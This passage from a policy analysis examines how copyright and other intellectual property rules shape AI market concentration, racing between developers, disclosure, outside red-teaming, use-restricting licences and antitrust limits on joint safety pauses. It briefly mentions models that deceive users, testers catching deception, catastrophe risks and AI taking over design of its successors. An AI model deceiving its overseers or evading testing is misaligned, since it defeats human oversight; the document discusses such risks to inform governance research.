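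This is good evidence that owning a platform does not guarantee a lead. But many of these entrants trained on public web pages without paying for them, so their success doesn't show that data would be no barrier if courts required licences. GPT-4 was also 20 months old by November 2024, so the 17 labs that had caught up with it had not necessarily reached the frontier.

Google has since gained ground too. Abbott and Marar put Gemini's share of the chatbot market at 14.6% in December 2025, compared with 61.3% for ChatGPT. Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Google's reach through Search and Android may explain that growth better than its training data does.

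Abbott and Marar also define a barrier to entry narrowly, as a cost that hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than intervention would. A licence fee could drive out half of the independent developers without meeting that definition, so their conclusion does not rule out that intellectual property concentrates AI.

Open-weight models are stronger and more recent evidence. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Customers therefore have alternatives to the leaders.

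That does not show that a small developer can keep up under strict copyright rules. US copyright owners can't easily enforce a judgment against Moonshot, which Anthropic has accused of distilling its models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's calculation, and Amazon has the largest capital budget of the four. Both estimates also leave out unreleased models, and Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones.

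### Market share and power

Market share is a company's portion of the sales or users in a market. Power over society or government is the ability to shape what people know, what officials decide or what others can do without the company's permission. The two often go together, but a company has little power over its customers if they can quickly switch to a competitor, even if it has most of the market. A company with few customers may still have a lot of power if a government depends on it and has no substitute.

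Almost all the evidence on intellectual property concerns markets: prices, entry, lawsuits and the gap between models. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, warns that dominant AI firms could gain "substantial economic and political influence", which is plausible, but he does not measure that influence. So even if copyright reduced the number of frontier developers from six to four, it would be unclear how much influence the remaining four would gain.

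Open-weight models probably limit developers' power more than their market share. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer decides, even if most people still pay for ChatGPT. But the ministry would still depend on somebody to train the next model.

Google's summaries are a clearer case of power, since AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and Google's software selects the sources for the summaries. Copyright and opt-outs can limit this power by letting publishers keep their work out, but they give readers no say in which sources are used. The UK regulator has addressed the problem more directly by requiring Google to rank results, including those in AI Overviews, by objective criteria.

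### The power of rights holders

Stronger rights would also give more power to the companies that own the most content. The licensing money is modest so far. News Corp's deal with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year, while News Corp's annual revenue is more than $8 billion. The right to refuse a license matters more because it lets an owner influence how an AI product works, as Universal did when it settled with Udio.

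Small owners gain much less, because AI companies won't change a product for the author of one blog. They can bargain better as a group. Radsch reports that a collective representing 99% of Denmark's publishers has signed up with ProRata, which keeps half of the income from its service. Such a group could get its members a fair price, but it could also withhold nearly all of a country's journalism from an AI company it disliked.

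The payments could also give AI companies some influence over the press. Google decides which publishers join its pilot, and a newspaper that relies on that income might hesitate to criticise Google. There seems to be no study of whether this has happened. A compulsory licence would reduce both kinds of power, because owners could not refuse to license their work to an AI company and the company could not choose whom to pay.

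## What would slower or more concentrated AI development mean for safety governance?

Slower AI development would make governance easier if people used the extra time well, and having fewer frontier developers might reduce the pressure to cut corners. But intellectual property law is a poor way to get either benefit. It delays developers based on whose work they copied rather than how dangerous their models are, and it seems to hurt small companies far from the frontier most. It also affects who may inspect a model, and at present probably hinders outside testers more than it helps them.

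### What extra time is worth

The main argument for delay is that it would give safety research, regulators and the public time to catch up with AI. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals people intend.

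*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month of delay lets safety researchers learn something that makes later models less dangerous, but also adds a month of exposure to the models that already exist. Delay helps only if the learning outweighs the exposure.

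In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. One more month would cut that chance to about 73%. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and also tried 25%, which makes a month of delay worth less.

A shortage of data might delay AI less than it first appears. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever developers do. Halving the share of computing used for research therefore delays the end of the period by only about four months, because developers have more chips by the time they reach the later stages. More chips could also partly make up for a shortage of text.

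### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument for having fewer developers. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

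A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n), so each extra team makes every team less careful. If this formula exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.

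The table applies the model's formulas to two examples. In the fierce race, μ is 2 and e is 1. In the milder race, μ is 6 and e is 0.5, so skill matters more than skipping precautions and the teams care less about who wins.

| What each team knows | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Milder race, 2 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
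| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but can reduce it in a milder race where each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. Extra teams matter because they make a close second more likely, but a team known to be far behind makes no difference. A copyright rule that drove out start-ups far from the frontier would therefore do little to make this kind of race safer. A lawsuit that slowed only the leader could make the race more dangerous, because it would shrink the lead that lets the leader be careful.

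The model assumes that there is a single winner, that there are no regulators or customers, and that precautions always slow development. Real developers sell their AI systems for years and can gain from a reputation for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that other AI companies became more interested in a safety practice after recruits told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in that account, but the effect is plausible.

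Gan also finds that developers race harder when there are more of them. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five reach the maximum of 95%. Gan chose the 50% figure to fit the scenario, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged behind chose the unsafe option more often. A law that left some developers further behind but still in the race might therefore make them less careful. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer in a distant second place has no reason to take extra risks. Players in a game are weak evidence about how companies behave, so it is hard to say whether the experiment or the model is closer to the truth.

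### Fewer developers to watch, and fewer to do the watching

A few developers are easier to oversee than dozens. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Getting 60 companies to agree would have been much harder. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

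A small group of companies can also influence its regulators more easily. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that AI companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The investor David Sacks has made a similar charge against Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, responds that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both points can be right, since a rule may make a product safer and still protect the companies that helped write it.

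Competitors can also check each other's work. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models for dangerous behaviour. Felstead (2025) gives this as an example of useful cooperation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and thinks such tests can reveal problems that one developer would miss in its own models. If only one developer remained at the frontier, nobody outside it would have comparable experience. The EU's top antitrust official argues that competition itself reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

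These arguments apply to concentration from any cause, and intellectual property has probably added little to it so far.

### Should anyone use copyright to slow AI?

Some campaigners want copyright to slow AI down. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, has proposed banning training on copyrighted material, partly to delay superintelligence. Using copyright this way has practical advantages because the law already exists, judges enforce it, and publishers and record labels will pay for the lawsuits.

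The main objection is that copyright law applies to dangerous and harmless models alike. Research papers and computer code are among the easiest texts to find under open licences, and they are closely related to the skills that worry safety researchers, such as hacking and biology. The Comma models, trained without unlicensed text, were weak on everyday activities but beat older Llama models at coding. A model trained under a strict copyright rule could therefore have little information about recent novels but still be good at finding security flaws.

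Copyright also stops slowing a developer once the developer pays. Anthropic's settlement with authors had nothing to do with how its models behave. A rich company can license the text it needs to train a dangerous model, while a university may not be able to afford the text to train a harmless one for research.

Lawsuits also reach only some developers. Gan calculates that if one of three developers cut its research almost to nothing, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If the same limit applied to all three, the risk would fall to about 6%. US copyright law is more like the limit on one developer, since copyright holders can't easily enforce it against Chinese companies.

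Civil-liberties groups reject stronger copyright for other reasons. Like the Justice Department, the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that only the largest companies could afford licences. The writer Cory Doctorow doubts that a new right over training would help artists, because publishers and labels would make them sign it away.

These objections are convincing. Copyright might still slow AI development somewhat by accident, but a rule based on a model's abilities would target the danger much better. In his November essay, Amodei proposes such legislation, including required testing and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the design of its successors.

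### What lawsuits and disclosure rules reveal

Copyright lawsuits give outsiders some information they would not otherwise have, such as the fact that Anthropic and Meta had used pirate libraries. But a company usually hands over documents under a court order that keeps them confidential. In the New York Times case, lawyers had to inspect OpenAI's training data on a secure computer without internet access. The public sees only what enters the open court record, and a settlement can end the process early. The lawyers are also looking for copying rather than for signs that a model deceives its users.

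Disclosure laws apply to more developers but ask for less detail.

- For the public summary that the EU's AI Act requires, the Commission's template asks developers to list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies.
- California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe their datasets on their websites. They have to state whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data, and whether they bought or licensed any of it.

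A safety tester would want to know different things, such as whether the training data included the answers to the test or descriptions of how testers catch deception. A list of domains helps somewhat with this, but a statement that a dataset contains copyrighted works is almost no help. Developers who treat their data as a trade secret resist even these rules, and xAI sued California over AB 2013 on that ground in December 2025.

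Copyright can also discourage developers from disclosing their training data. Books3, the pirated collection, was part of the Pile, a public dataset that researchers used to study how training data shapes a model. A Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 taken offline in 2023. The books' authors had a fair complaint, but developers could conclude that they can avoid lawsuits by keeping their datasets secret. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's training data that year, citing competition and safety.

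Secrecy can sometimes improve safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

Gan finds that the race could slow if every developer published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and all would settle at the pace they would choose together. This is compatible with Armstrong's earlier model, in which teams learn how far ahead a rival is but not the methods that put it there. Trade secrecy prevents such sharing. Gan acknowledges that in practice developers publish late and withhold some research, and that their releases also reach foreign rivals.

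### Who may test a model

Outside testers often have to break a developer's rules to do their work. They may send prompts that the terms of use forbid, or open a new account after the company closes the old one. When the New York Times showed in court that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI accused it of paying someone to "hack" the product with prompts that broke its terms. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could recreate scenes from films.

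Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act adds another risk by prohibiting people from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the Copyright Office's advice. Researchers asked for one for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian refused in October 2024. The Office had concluded that the obstacles came mostly from the companies' control over accounts and servers, which an exemption would not change.

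That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a researcher whose account is closed has no access, whatever copyright law permits. But it left researchers facing both legal doubt and account bans.

Shayne Longpre, who led the count of website opt-outs, and more than 20 colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They would also protect those people's accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by offering an independent appeal against suspensions. The proposal would protect only conduct that meets the rules, so a criminal could not gain protection just by posing as a researcher.

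A safe harbour would not let testers see how a developer trained its model. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check the training process as well as the finished model, and Anthropic has begun doing this. These evaluators can learn far more than a member of the public with an account, but they may be reluctant to embarrass the developer if it chooses them. Good oversight probably needs both these evaluators and testers protected by a safe harbour.

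Anyone can test an open-weight model without an account, and the developer cannot cut off access to a downloaded copy. If intellectual property law drove out open-weight developers, outside researchers would lose the models they can study most freely. Open weights also let a malicious user remove a model's safeguards, so their overall effect on safety is disputed.

### Licences that forbid dangerous uses

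Some owners use their rights to make a technology safer. Responsible AI licences let people use and adapt a model but forbid listed harmful uses, and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the same limits. The developers of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion adopted these licences in 2022, and about 40,000 models and software projects used them by the end of 2023.

The idea has a precedent in genetics. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. When the Broad Institute, a research centre, licensed its gene-editing patents to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it prohibited their use for gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco for smoking. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped invent gene drives based on the same technique, hoped to use patent rights to make laboratories disclose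 their plans before starting experiments.

The Broad Institute could expect Monsanto to comply with its licence terms because a seed company sells its products openly and needs the licence. An AI developer has less control over people who download its model's weights. It may have no copyright in the weights, and it can't see what people do with them on their own computers. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model, although Meta prohibited military uses. Meta called the use unauthorised, but the researchers already had the model.

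Use restrictions may still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they are least effective against the people who worry safety researchers most.

A patent that every developer needed would be a stronger tool. Google's transformer patents are the closest candidate, and in theory Google could license them only to companies that meet safety standards. But that would make Google the regulator of its own competitors, and its open-source licence has already given away some of those rights.

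### Patents on safety methods

A patent on a safety method can slow its spread. The inventor Stephen Gass patented a table saw that stops almost instantly when the blade touches skin. Established manufacturers did not adopt it, so he founded SawStop to sell the saws himself. When Bosch introduced its own version, SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which blocked imports of the Bosch saw in 2017. The patents also complicated regulation, because a rule requiring such saws would have forced buyers towards one company. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up a key patent if the government adopted the rule.

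Volvo did the opposite in 1959, when it let other carmakers use its patented three-point seat belt for free.

Patents are probably a smaller problem for AI safety at the moment. Developers publish many of their safety methods, and patents on training methods are hard to enforce. A patent holder could more easily restrict a safety tool that customers can see, such as a filter or a watermark. A government that wanted to require such a tool would be wise to get the holder to promise free or cheap licences first.

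### Safety agreements between competitors

A smaller number of frontier developers would find it easier to agree to slow down, but also easier to disguise a cartel as a safety measure. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, whatever its justification.

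Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look just like an agreement to limit output. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead compares several designs for a pause after a model fails a safety test, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

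| Design | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Medium | One company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | High | A court might consider it illegal per se |

Unfortunately, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective and also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

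In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to coordinate their pace and for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some safety talks. Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that his company would not wait for a waiver. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

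Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. The Trump administration called their bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption they seek as broad. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader does gain if everyone slows down at once, because its lead lasts longer. That is a good reason not to let the companies write the terms, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be bad.

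The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most antitrust experts who answered a question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One respondent warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department states in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department reviewed cooperation between rivals this way in 1997, when it wrote a letter for the MPEG-2 patent pool. But a letter does not stop private lawsuits like the one filed in September.

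There are other ways to reduce the doubt about antitrust law. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate AI security work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. He is probably right about sharing test methods or accident reports, which doesn't restrict anyone's output, but a joint limit on the speed of development carries much more legal risk.

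Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold of danger. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so they would need no waiver. Smaller developers could also try to influence the rule before it passed, which they could not do if a few large companies agreed on it in private. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.
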